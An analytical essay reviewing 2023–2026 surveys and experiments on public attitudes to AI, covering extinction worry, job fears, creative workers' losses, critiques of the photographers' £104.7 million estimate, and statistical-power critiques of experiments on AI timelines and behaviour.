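Still, pollsters who weren't campaigning also found majorities for regulation, including the Quinnipiac poll and the Annenberg survey, which universities pay for. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Dupont and colleagues' report has a foreword from the Center for Data Innovation, which wants Americans to adopt AI faster, yet only 23% of the report's respondents liked the idea of superintelligence. The least favourable result came from a poll that the blogger paid for out of curiosity. Sponsorship seems to have affected the size of the majorities, and which ones made headlines, more than which side won.

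### How many people fear extinction

In 2026 a newspaper could truthfully report that about a quarter of Americans, or about three-quarters, were worried that AI might wipe out humanity.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
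| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | A high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The ABC figure comes from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The figure from the magazine *The Argument* comes from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Another poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

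Most of these answers are compatible. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, as the median AI researcher did in 2023, can be concerned about it without thinking it likely. The 53% and the 27% are harder to reconcile, since both are shares of people who thought it likely. Half of those people probably didn't change their minds in eight months when other measures of concern were rising or steady. The Yahoo poll listed the statement about extinction among several others about AI's future, and people who had just agreed that AI might escape human control may have found it easy to go on to agree with this one.

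When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Answers to a question that mentions only "AI" and "human survival" reflect both fears.

### The trend since 2021

The best evidence on how public opinion has changed comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that has asked the same question since 2021. The question is whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest survey, in June 2026, included 3,488 adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age.

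| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The total has barely moved since then, because concern has risen from 42% to 55% among young adults, despite a dip in 2024, but fallen from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

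Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47% in the last year. Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports a higher figure and a faster rise, with 55% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac didn't offer that option, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or give no opinion.

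Respondents to the Annenberg survey in February and March 2026 were similarly pessimistic. Over ten years, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, 42% a negative one and 32% an equal mixture. The survey has no earlier round for comparison.

The AI Policy Institute is the exception on age. It found that only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. It recruited from online survey panels, and young people who join them may like technology more than others their age.

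The warnings from company leaders in September 2026 had no visible effect on the share of people who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good. It was 53% at the end of that month, about the same as in March. In October, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This may be only a small increase since 2023, when the Sentience Institute found 49%, because 19% of its respondents said they were uncertain. Among those with an opinion, 60% already thought AI was moving too fast.

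### My job and everyone else's

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but fewer workers worry about losing their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs within 20 years, and Gallup found that 79% expected fewer within 10.

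Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggests that people would rather predict a tougher job market than picture themselves losing out in it. That may be true, but people could also give these answers without deceiving themselves. If AI eliminated one job in five, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the four workers in five who thought theirs was safe. Fewer openings also hurt job seekers more than people with jobs, which may be why 81% of the youngest group in Quinnipiac's poll expected a decrease.

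The share of workers who say they worry about their own jobs also depends on how the question is asked. Annenberg found 41% worried, while Quinnipiac found 30% in almost the same weeks. But Annenberg asked about losing a job *or having hours cut*, and it polled mostly online, where people may admit to worry more readily than to an interviewer on the phone. In May 2023, 24% of workers told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI replacing them, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), so personal worry has grown only modestly since ChatGPT's first months.

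The gap extends beyond work. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 50% said it was good for them personally. People judge AI's effect on themselves partly from using it, but they have to rely on news and forecasts to judge its effect on society. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, could clearly picture driverless trucks ending his job by running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night. He mentioned *Terminator* when discussing whether AI might turn on humanity, and said he didn't know where it would land.

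### Outside the United States

Americans were more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026).

The most detailed comparison comes from Sweden, where 82.6% of respondents in 2024 expected AI to bring very significant medical advances and 40.9% expected a very large increase in unemployment. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents by their pattern of answers and found that 47% were broadly optimistic, 42% expected medical progress but also serious harm, and 11% expected little of either. Better-educated people were more likely to be optimists. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

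People in the United Kingdom were mainly anxious about AI even before chatbots became popular, according to a 2019 study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal that Fors Connolly and colleagues cite. These findings don't show how people in Britain or Sweden feel now, after two years of major improvements in AI.

### Would people change their minds if they saw it?

These polls may be poor guides to how people will react to AGI itself. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, argues that most people have never really imagined a machine with superhuman intelligence and goals of its own, because they are bad at imagining hypothetical situations and the AI they know answers a question and then stops. If they met a clever, persistent system that acted on its own, their feelings could change within weeks, as they did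 about COVID-19, when alarm spread from a few people to everyone else.

AI agents have since acquired some of what the essay says was missing, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Yet concern in Pew's survey was the same in June 2026 as in 2023, and Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm didn't rise between March and September. This may be because most people haven't seen these agents, and most participants in Engagious' focus groups hadn't heard of the incident. But that explanation makes the essay's argument hard to disprove, because any lack of alarm can be taken as proof that AGI isn't visible yet.

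The jump from 38% to 52% in Pew's polling in 2023 is better evidence for the essay, because it shows that opinion can move quickly once people can try a new kind of AI. But the two open letters about pausing AI and the risk of extinction came out in the same months, so the increase may have been a reaction to them as well as to the chatbot.

The comparison with COVID-19 is weaker than it looks. In early 2020, people could see hospitals filling up and could protect themselves by staying at home. AGI might arrive as a series of better products, without a single day when everyone notices or an obvious way to respond. The essay suggests that widespread job losses could also set off a sudden change, which seems more plausible because people would see the losses themselves.

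Opinion could also move towards approval, a possibility the essay neglects. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Someone who opposes superintelligence in the abstract might feel differently about a system that had just cured a relative's cancer. With 75% already calling superintelligence a bad idea, opposition has little room to spread, but it could become more urgent. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

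A reader of the essay predicted that the parties would split, with Republicans favouring speed and Democrats favouring safety. There were signs of this in October 2026, when about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 40% of Democrats but 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it.

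## Surveys of artists and other creative workers

Creative workers worry much more about losing work to AI than American workers in general do. In October 2025 the Freelance League of Japan received 24,991 responses to an online survey, mostly from illustrators and manga artists. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* that 93.3% of respondents feared losing current or future work, but only about 12% had earned less because of AI.

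Other surveys found that many more people had already lost work or income, up to 58% among British photographers. The surveys counted different kinds of loss, from a single commission to a fall in a year's income, and nearly all had self-selected respondents.

### Proof of being an artist

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 visual artists, run from October 2025 to January 2026. Anyone who had earned any money from visual art could take part, though three-quarters of respondents made their living mainly from it. The researchers recruited 343 respondents through social media, starting with artists in Jiang's own network, and required a portfolio or similar proof that they were artists before sending them a personal link to the survey. The other 35 came from flyers at a professional convention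 or through artists Jiang trusted, and the researchers didn't check them further. Respondents were not paid.

Almost everyone (99%) disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. In their work, 85% never used it and 88% never used it to make images. It had disrupted the employment or business of 61%. Just over half (54%) said AI had reduced their income, 43% were neutral, and the remaining 3% or so had gained. But 90% thought AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, so at least a third saw fewer opportunities without saying that their income had fallen. A third had shorter deadlines than before.

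Although a portfolio proves that someone is an artist, the survey's respondents may not be typical of artists. Jiang, a professional illustrator as well as a researcher, told people that the survey was about AI's effects on their workplaces, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have attracted those with strong complaints. Two-thirds of respondents identified as LGBTQ+, a much higher share than in the general population, which may partly reflect who received the invitations.

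Surveys that recruited participants differently found far more use of AI. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026) reports that 94% of British creative workers use it in some part of their process, although 70% fear it will replace creative roles. In Gallup's panel of American workers, about one in four people in artistic occupations use AI frequently, according to Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields*. Gallup did not recruit its panel to talk about AI, which makes its figure more believable as an average, but it counts actors, dancers and disc jockeys as artists. Jiang and colleagues' survey is better evidence of what working life is like for artists who refuse to use AI than of how common they are, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that 85% of all artists never use AI.

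### Pressure to use it, and not to

In their written answers, artists described pressure both to use AI and to avoid it. When asked whether their bosses or clients encouraged AI, roughly a third of respondents said they encouraged it, a third said they discouraged it, and a third chose "neither". Some chose "neither" because their clients disagreed with each other. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly forbade AI, while advertising clients were less bothered.

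Encouragement to use AI came mostly from employers. One respondent's former boss had said that anyone who wanted a future at the company needed to embrace AI, even though departments that tried it reported that it did some jobs much worse. Another artist said AI was so strongly encouraged that using it felt mandatory. Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged AI, because of worries about copyright, quality or their reputation. An illustrator wrote that being caught using it was "a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors would immediately blacklist the artist. Some freelancers looked for clients who wanted work made without AI. Salaried artists in this survey seem to have had less freedom than freelancers to refuse to use it.

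Artists who refuse to use a generator may still have to work with its pictures. Clients sent some of them generated images as a starting point, and 45% came across AI images in their practice every day. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) describes similar experiences from a survey of more than 2,000 American arts graduates. A client asked one artist to recreate a generated picture in her own style, and another artist who was hesitant about AI was told to "get over it".

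Refusing to use AI also creates extra work. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had seen other artists falsely accused of using AI and now records the making of most pieces as proof. In a Japanese survey of about 300 creators in spring 2026, 24% said clients had asked them to prove they hadn't used AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

### The photographers' £104.7 million

The Association of Photographers, a British trade body, surveyed its members about AI in January 2026. Among those who answered, 58% had lost commissioned work to AI, and the average loss was £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives an estimated loss of £104.7 million across the whole membership.

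That total is £34,900 multiplied by 3,000 members. The previous year's total, which the association's chief executive gives as £43.2 million in Doran's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, is likewise £14,400 multiplied by 3,000. The calculation assumes that members who did not answer the survey lost as much as those who did, although people who have lost work have more reason to reply. It also treats every member as a working photographer, whereas the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) says that the 3,000 include assistants, agents, businesses, students and college courses. It applies the average loss to members who lost nothing, which is correct only if the average counted respondents who lost nothing as zero.

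The average seems to come from very few people. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* gives a combined loss of "£1,012 million ($1.4M)". The dollar figure suggests that this should read £1.012 million, and dividing that by the £34,900 average gives 29 people. If only 29 photographers reported an amount, one who lost £500,000 would add about £17,000 to the average. A few large losses could therefore account for the whole increase since 2025.

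The survey may also have had only about 130 respondents, not the 600 or so, a fifth of members, that news reports give. PhotoWorkout lists seven results to one decimal place, such as the 89.9% who would not license their work for AI training, and all seven are exactly what whole numbers of people out of 129 would produce. Members also licensed 628,000 commissioned images in total, at an average of 4,800 each, which makes about 131 photographers. Perhaps a fifth of some smaller class of members replied, and reporters applied the fraction to all 3,000.

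| Who lost £34,900 on average | People | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Those who apparently gave a figure | 29 | £1.0 million |
| 58% of 129 respondents | 75 | £2.6 million |
| 58% of 600 respondents | 348 | £12.1 million |
| 58% of all members | 1,740 | £60.7 million |
| Every member | 3,000 | £104.7 million |

The same problem affects the reported 65% fall in licensed images. The previous year's figures, 1.8 million images in total and 10,500 per photographer, imply about 171 photographers, so the total fell partly because fewer people were counted. The number of images per photographer still fell by 54%. The association's press release also said that income was "down by 142%", which is impossible. Reported losses had risen by 142%, while respondents' overall income had risen by 10%.

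The share of photographers losing work is a more robust figure than the average loss, but it has changed unevenly. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* gives 30% in September 2024, 58% five months later, and still 58% in January 2026, when the average loss had more than doubled. AI may have abruptly taken work from many photographers and then only increased the losses of those same people, but small groups of different respondents could easily produce the same pattern.

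### Why the figures run from 12% to 58%

Most surveys of illustrators and cartoonists give figures between the Japanese one and the photographers'. 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) reports that 46% of British respondents to the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey had lost work because a client chose generative AI. Doran put the figure at 32% the year before. The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International* reports that 36% of 689 British comics creators surveyed believed or knew that they had lost work or income to AI.

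| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance League of Japan, 2025 | 24,991 creative workers | Income down by at least a tenth in a year | 12% |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association, 2026 | About 300 Japanese visual creators | Any fall in income in the past year | 22% |
| UK comics creators | 689 cartoonists and other creators | Believing or knowing that work or income was lost | 36% |
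| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | British illustrators | Ever losing work to a client's use of AI | 46% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | 378 verified artists, mostly American | AI having reduced income | 54% |
| Association of Photographers, 2026 | British photographers, perhaps 129 of them | Losing commissioned work | 58% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the second-to-last column. An artist who loses a commission may find another, so losing work is much more common than losing income. Most of the photographers, for example, had lost commissions in a year when their income rose on average. The share of artists who say they have *ever* lost work also tends to rise over time, because an illustrator who lost one book cover commission in 2023 will still answer yes in 2030.

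The results of the two Japanese income surveys differ less than they appear to. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* breaks down the Freelance League's 12%: 9.3% of respondents had lost between a tenth and half of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. The 12% excludes anyone who had lost less than a tenth. In the Nikkei survey, a fifth of those who had lost income had lost half or more, which is about 4% of all respondents. That survey had only 300 respondents, so the difference between 4% and 2.7% could be chance. Most of the difference between the surveys is in smaller losses, though six months of improvement in generators may also have contributed.

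Respondents also have to work out why they lost the job, because clients rarely explain. A client who stops calling may have switched to AI, hired someone cheaper or run out of money. The comics survey allowed for this by counting people who believed, without knowing, that AI was responsible. Most respondents to the other surveys were probably guessing too, but the published percentages don't show this.

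Who chooses to reply can also skew the results. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, apparently an invitation to its 2026 survey, told illustrators that the association would use their answers in campaigning and conversations with government. It sensibly asked for replies from people unaffected by AI too, but a busy illustrator with no complaints has little reason to spend time on it. The invitation added that "the more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes", but that holds only if the additional respondents resemble those who stay silent. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 photographers answered. The true share who had lost work would be 12% if none of the others had lost any, and 92% if all of them had.

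The question's high bar for a loss explains the low Japanese figure better than a shortage of worried respondents does. Of the respondents, 88.6% called AI a serious threat to their livelihood, and a group that anxious should, if anything, over-represent people who had lost income.

Attitudes to AI also differ between trades. In a survey by the Japan Illustration Association, 76% of manga artists and 59% of illustrators disliked AI, while web and graphic designers tended to find it useful, according to Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan’s Manga Artists and Illustrators*. Photographers in the British association often work for advertisers, and Jiang and colleagues' illustrator found such clients more relaxed about AI than publishers. The closest evidence on film workers comes from *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025), a project that worked with Bectu, the union for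 British film and television crews, and Equity, the performers' union. The project's summary, the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings*, reports that freelancers suffered most and that women described worse effects than men. Surveys of freelancers should therefore find more losses than surveys that include salaried workers.

### What has happened and what they expect

The project's respondents were also more pessimistic about AI's future effects on them than about its effects so far, as were respondents in almost every survey that asks about both. In the Nikkei survey, 22% had lost income and 49% expected their income to fall within three years. The Institute for the Future of Work reports that 39% of British novelists had already lost income and 51% thought AI would eventually replace them entirely.

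These fears could be exaggerated. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 58.5% of the nearly 27,000 illustrators, photographers, writers and others in a May 2023 Japanese survey worried about losing their jobs. Two and a half years later, only 12% of the Freelance League's respondents had lost a tenth or more of their income in the past year. But most of the 2023 respondents weren't predicting job losses by a particular date, and image generators have kept improving.

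Surveys of working artists also miss people who have stopped being artists. One costume designer who had seen employers replace artists with ChatGPT told Jiang and colleagues about plans to leave for a doctorate in another subject. In the Nikkei survey, 6% of respondents had decided to give up creative work or were considering closing their business. Once these people leave, they will no longer receive the questionnaire, and the share of remaining artists who report losses may fall.

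Unlike most American workers, artists don't expect their own jobs to be spared. Some of the difference must come from sampling, since the surveys of workers used broad samples while the artists volunteered to discuss AI. But sampling probably doesn't explain all of it, because an illustrator can already see a picture that a client generated, whereas an office worker who hears that AGI is coming has to imagine what it would do to the job.

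### Consent, ownership and pay

*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024), an older survey, asked what artists would regard as fair. It collected 459 complete answers between March and September 2023. About half the participants came through social media, flyers and emails, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. They only had to describe themselves as artists or work in a related field, and about 44% considered themselves professionals.

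These artists viewed AI much more favorably than the ones Jiang and colleagues surveyed. While 62% saw AI as a threat to art workers, 45% called it a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements. Nearly half had used AI to make art, and those who had were less likely to see it as a threat. Using the tools may have eased their concerns, or artists who were less worried may have been more likely to try them.

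The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had used AI to make a picture recognisably in their style. 41% thought they should own the picture themselves, 39% thought the person who made it with AI should, and 27% thought the model's developers should. These were separate questions, and some participants must have chosen more than one owner, since the answers add up to more than 100%. Participants agreed much more on disclosure, with 80% wanting developers to list in detail the art they train on.

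Lovato and colleagues found that 37% of participants wanted some form of payment, 29% objected to companies or other people profiting from their art, and 22% were willing to donate their work or said they didn't need to profit. The researchers write that half the participants needed no compensation and cared instead about who profited, but only the 29% raised that concern.

Later surveys asked whether developers should need permission, which Lovato and colleagues had not. Among the Freelance League's respondents, 61.6% wanted developers to ask first and 26.6% wanted training on creative work prohibited in principle. When the league offered several ways of sharing revenue, a third of respondents rejected them all, which was the most common answer. Among the British photographers, 85.3% wanted training to be allowed only if the owner opts in, and nine in ten said they would refuse to license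 their work for it. Campaigners for licensing deals are therefore seeking something that many of these artists say they wouldn't use, though a serious offer of money might persuade some of them.

### Artists who expect to gain

In the Nikkei survey, 9% of artists said their income had already risen, fewer than half as many as said it had fallen. Among Jiang and colleagues' respondents, 17% were positive about their career's future, though only 1% said AI had helped their career grow. The optimists typically thought that customers would value handmade art more, that the disruption in their field would pass, or that they could adapt. An illustrator who also makes traditional prints said that the spread of generated pictures had "just brought me more customers", a gain that would last only as long as buyers disliked AI.

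Surveys by companies that sell AI tools find more positive attitudes to AI among artists. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 creative professionals in the United States, Britain and Japan, presents them as deciding for themselves where AI fits into their work. Luma, which sells tools for generating video, surveyed 760 American creative professionals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Study Finds AI Has Become Mainstream in Creative Work* (2026), 71% said that AI brought more benefits than drawbacks for productivity, though 62% were very or extremely concerned about relying on it too much.

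The financial gains from higher productivity could go to creative agencies or to their clients. In Luma's survey, 55% of people at creative agencies expected AI to justify higher fees because they could offer clients more. But 53% of people at companies that hire such agencies expected to spend less on them because AI would let their own staff do the work.

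## Experiments that told people transformative AI is near

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University told some Americans that AI could threaten their jobs in 2026, and others that this would happen in 2030 or 2060. They wanted to know whether an earlier date makes people worry more and expect more help from the government. Their article, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that it generally doesn't.

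Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 adults into four groups of about 610. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for when this "transformative AI" would arrive. The fourth group, the control, saw no timeline.

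Afterwards, respondents estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated how much they worried about job loss and how strongly they supported policies including a universal basic income, limits on automation, and more funding for retraining and AI research.

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups of readers combined were modestly more concerned than the control group about technology causing unemployment, but wanted the same policies. UC Merced's account of the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that readers expected automation somewhat sooner and that, taken separately, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss.

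Comparing readers of a text with the control group measures the effect of the whole text, including the experts and the list of threatened professions. Measuring the effect of the date requires comparing the three texts with each other. People who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was decades away. The texts' small effect may have come from bringing up the subject, regardless of the date given.

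### Why a near date was supposed to matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the idea that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and well-dressed people, but by the day before is working out what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

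If people think more concretely about AI when it seems nearer, someone who reads that it will arrive in 2060 might think about the future of work, whereas someone who reads 2026 should think about next year's rent. The more concrete thought should worry people more and make retraining or a basic income more attractive. Menon and Zhang didn't find this pattern, and the only text that clearly raised worry about job loss gave the most distant date.

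Supporters of the theory can reconcile it with Menon and Zhang's result, because time is only one of its four kinds of distance. The others are physical distance, social distance and unlikelihood. For a reader who finds the 2026 forecast absurd, job-threatening AI is close in time but very distant in likelihood, and the theory could then accommodate almost any reaction. That flexibility makes it less useful for predicting how people will respond to a forecast.

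A more serious problem is that near events may hardly make people think more concretely. Calderon and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with 2,941 people, who chose between two descriptions of everyday actions in the near or distant future. Locking a door, for instance, could be described as putting a key in the lock or, more abstractly, as securing the house. The average answers of the near-future and distant-future groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations in the original study, a very large effect, but by 0.08 in the new one.

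Similar tests of physical distance and likelihood found even smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The test of social distance found the opposite of the expected effect until the researchers adjusted for some descriptions sounding more positive than others. Altogether, 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions took part.

Calderon and colleagues didn't test whether nearness affects worry or behaviour. But according to the theory, nearness affects both by making people's thoughts more concrete. If it hardly does that, Menon and Zhang had little reason to expect an effect on either.

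### What 610 people per group can show

A finding of no effect means little if the study was too small to detect one. Suppose half the control group supports a policy. The smallest difference that two groups of this size would usually reveal is:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 610) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points

The square root is the typical difference that chance alone produces between two such groups. If the true difference is 2.8 times that size, the result will be significant at the usual 5% level in four out of five studies, which statisticians call 80% power.

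| True difference in support | Chance that groups of 610 would reveal it | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11% | 9,800 |
| 4 points | 29% | 2,450 |
| 6 points | 55% | 1,090 |
| 8 points | 80% | 610 |
| 10 points | 94% | 390 |

If the 2026 text had raised support for a basic income from 50% to 54%, Menon and Zhang would probably have missed it. To detect that reliably, they would have needed slightly more people in each group than they had in the whole study. Combining the three groups of readers helps, but only reduces the smallest detectable difference to about 6.5 points. (Respondents rated their worry rather than answering yes or no, and ratings can reveal somewhat smaller effects.)

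The study therefore gives good evidence against a large shift in policy preferences. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban changed by 42 points depending on which alternative respondents were offered. Telling people that AGI would arrive 34 years sooner clearly had no effect that large. But even if two groups had given identical answers, the true difference between them could have been as much as 5 points in either direction, which is enough to decide a close vote.

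The result for the 2060 text needs the same caution. A significant effect for that text but not for the 2026 one doesn't show that the 2060 forecast caused more worry, although ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that it did. With groups of this size, a 6-point rise on a yes-or-no question would be significant and a 5-point rise wouldn't. Menon and Zhang also compared three texts with the control group, so there was up to a 14% chance that at least one would seem to affect worry even if none of them did.

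### Disbelief, fixed opinions or a weak text

Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable than a date two years away. Many people probably did, but the researchers didn't test this. Disbelief also explains only why the 2026 text didn't raise worry, not why the 2060 text did. According to ScienceBlog, readers became more worried about losing work within the next decade, but someone who believed that job-threatening AI was 36 years away should have worried less about the next ten. Either those readers ignored the year and remembered only that AI might take jobs, or the result was a fluke.

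A larger experiment two months later offers some support for the idea that people resist forecasts about the near future. In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan. One group was told that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of jobs, and another group was told 47%. The employees gave their own estimates for one, five and ten years ahead, before and after being told the figure.

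People changed their ten-year estimates most and their one-year estimates least. For each percentage point of difference between the expert figure and their own, Americans moved their one-year estimate by 0.02 points and their ten-year estimate by 0.07. (The article's discussion of the Japanese results gives 3 points where it should give 0.03.) At that rate, hearing 47% instead of 14% raised an American's ten-year estimate by only about two points and the one-year estimate by less than one. The texts said only that AI could replace these jobs "in the future", so people may have taken the figures as long-term forecasts and seen little reason to change their one-year estimates.

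The figures deserved some scepticism. Aoki and colleagues took them from estimates of how many jobs were "exposed" to automation, but changed the word to "replaced" because they thought people might interpret "exposed" in different ways. The 47% came from Frey and Osborne, who made their estimate years before ChatGPT was released.

Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". In Aoki and colleagues' American sample, 46% of people left even their ten-year estimate unchanged, and about a fifth moved their one-year estimate away from the expert figure. People who were confident in their first answer changed it about a third as much as those who weren't.

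But beliefs about AI and jobs do change outside experiments. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that American workers' fear of losing a job to AI grew sharply between December 2024 and December 2025. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that by late 2025 the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Workers seem to have changed their minds after a year of using AI, reading the news and watching employers, though a paragraph from unnamed experts hadn't persuaded people in the experiments.

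That suggests the text was weak, and a detailed argument about AI's dangers or a politician's speech might have a larger effect. Still, the three texts together raised concern about unemployment, though they didn't change policy preferences.

Researchers disagree about what people want once they are worried. In three earlier experiments by Zhang, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), making people more aware of automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people who worried about technology wanted governments to slow it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for those who lose out. But Golin and Rauh found in an experiment that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution,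 according to Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023).

Menon and Zhang's result is consistent with worry having some effect on policy preferences. Suppose their texts made an extra 6% of readers worried, and half of them came to support a basic income. Support would rise by 3 percentage points, and even the comparison that combined all three texts would detect that rise only about one time in four. A small increase in worry and a weak connection between worry and policy preferences would therefore be enough to produce their result, whether or not anyone believed the date.

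### Coin flips in Goma and Bukavu

Two much smaller experiments reported that news of an AI revolution makes people less honest. In *Anticipating AI Revolution*, researchers in the Democratic Republic of Congo told some participants about AI's revolutionary capabilities, then gave everyone a coin-flip task in which they could earn money by lying. There were 105 participants in Goma and 180 in Bukavu.

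In tasks of this kind, people report their own coin flips and are paid for one of the two results. Researchers can't tell who lied, because anyone may have been lucky, but a group that reports far more winning flips than chance allows must include some liars. In both cities, the people who had heard about AI reported significantly more winning flips than the control group. They also scored higher on a scale of moral disengagement, which measures how readily people excuse conduct they would normally think wrong.

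The researchers proposed that when people hear that AI is about to transform society, they become unsure which rules will survive, find it easier to excuse breaking them (moral disengagement), and cheat. The last step failed because moral disengagement didn't account for the extra winning flips, so the experiments don't support this explanation. The researchers concluded that the link must be direct, but that restates the finding without explaining it.

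The small samples are a bigger weakness. With the Goma participants split evenly and one flip each, the two groups would have had to differ by about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and in Bukavu by about 21. Several flips per person would make smaller differences easier to detect. Small studies that find significant effects also tend to exaggerate them, because only unusually large results reach significance. The second experiment makes a fluke less likely, but the same researchers ran it with the same method, so a replication by an independent team would be a better check.

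Even if the effect is real, AI may not have caused it. A story about any great upheaval, such as a new currency or a change of government, might have made people feel that the old rules no longer applied, and a control group that hears about no upheaval can't rule this out. People in Goma and Bukavu have also lived through years of armed conflict, so they may react differently to news of a coming upheaval than people in safer places would.

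### Careers, courses and savings

Forecasts of job losses have had mixed effects on personal plans, such as learning a skill, choosing a different course or saving money. Aoki and colleagues found no significant effect on people's willingness to learn about generative AI in Japan or the United States. In Japan, 75% of those who heard the 47% figure wanted to use it at work, compared with 70% of those who heard 14%. In the United States, it was 63% in both groups. These figures exclude people who were already using it, who may have been the keenest.

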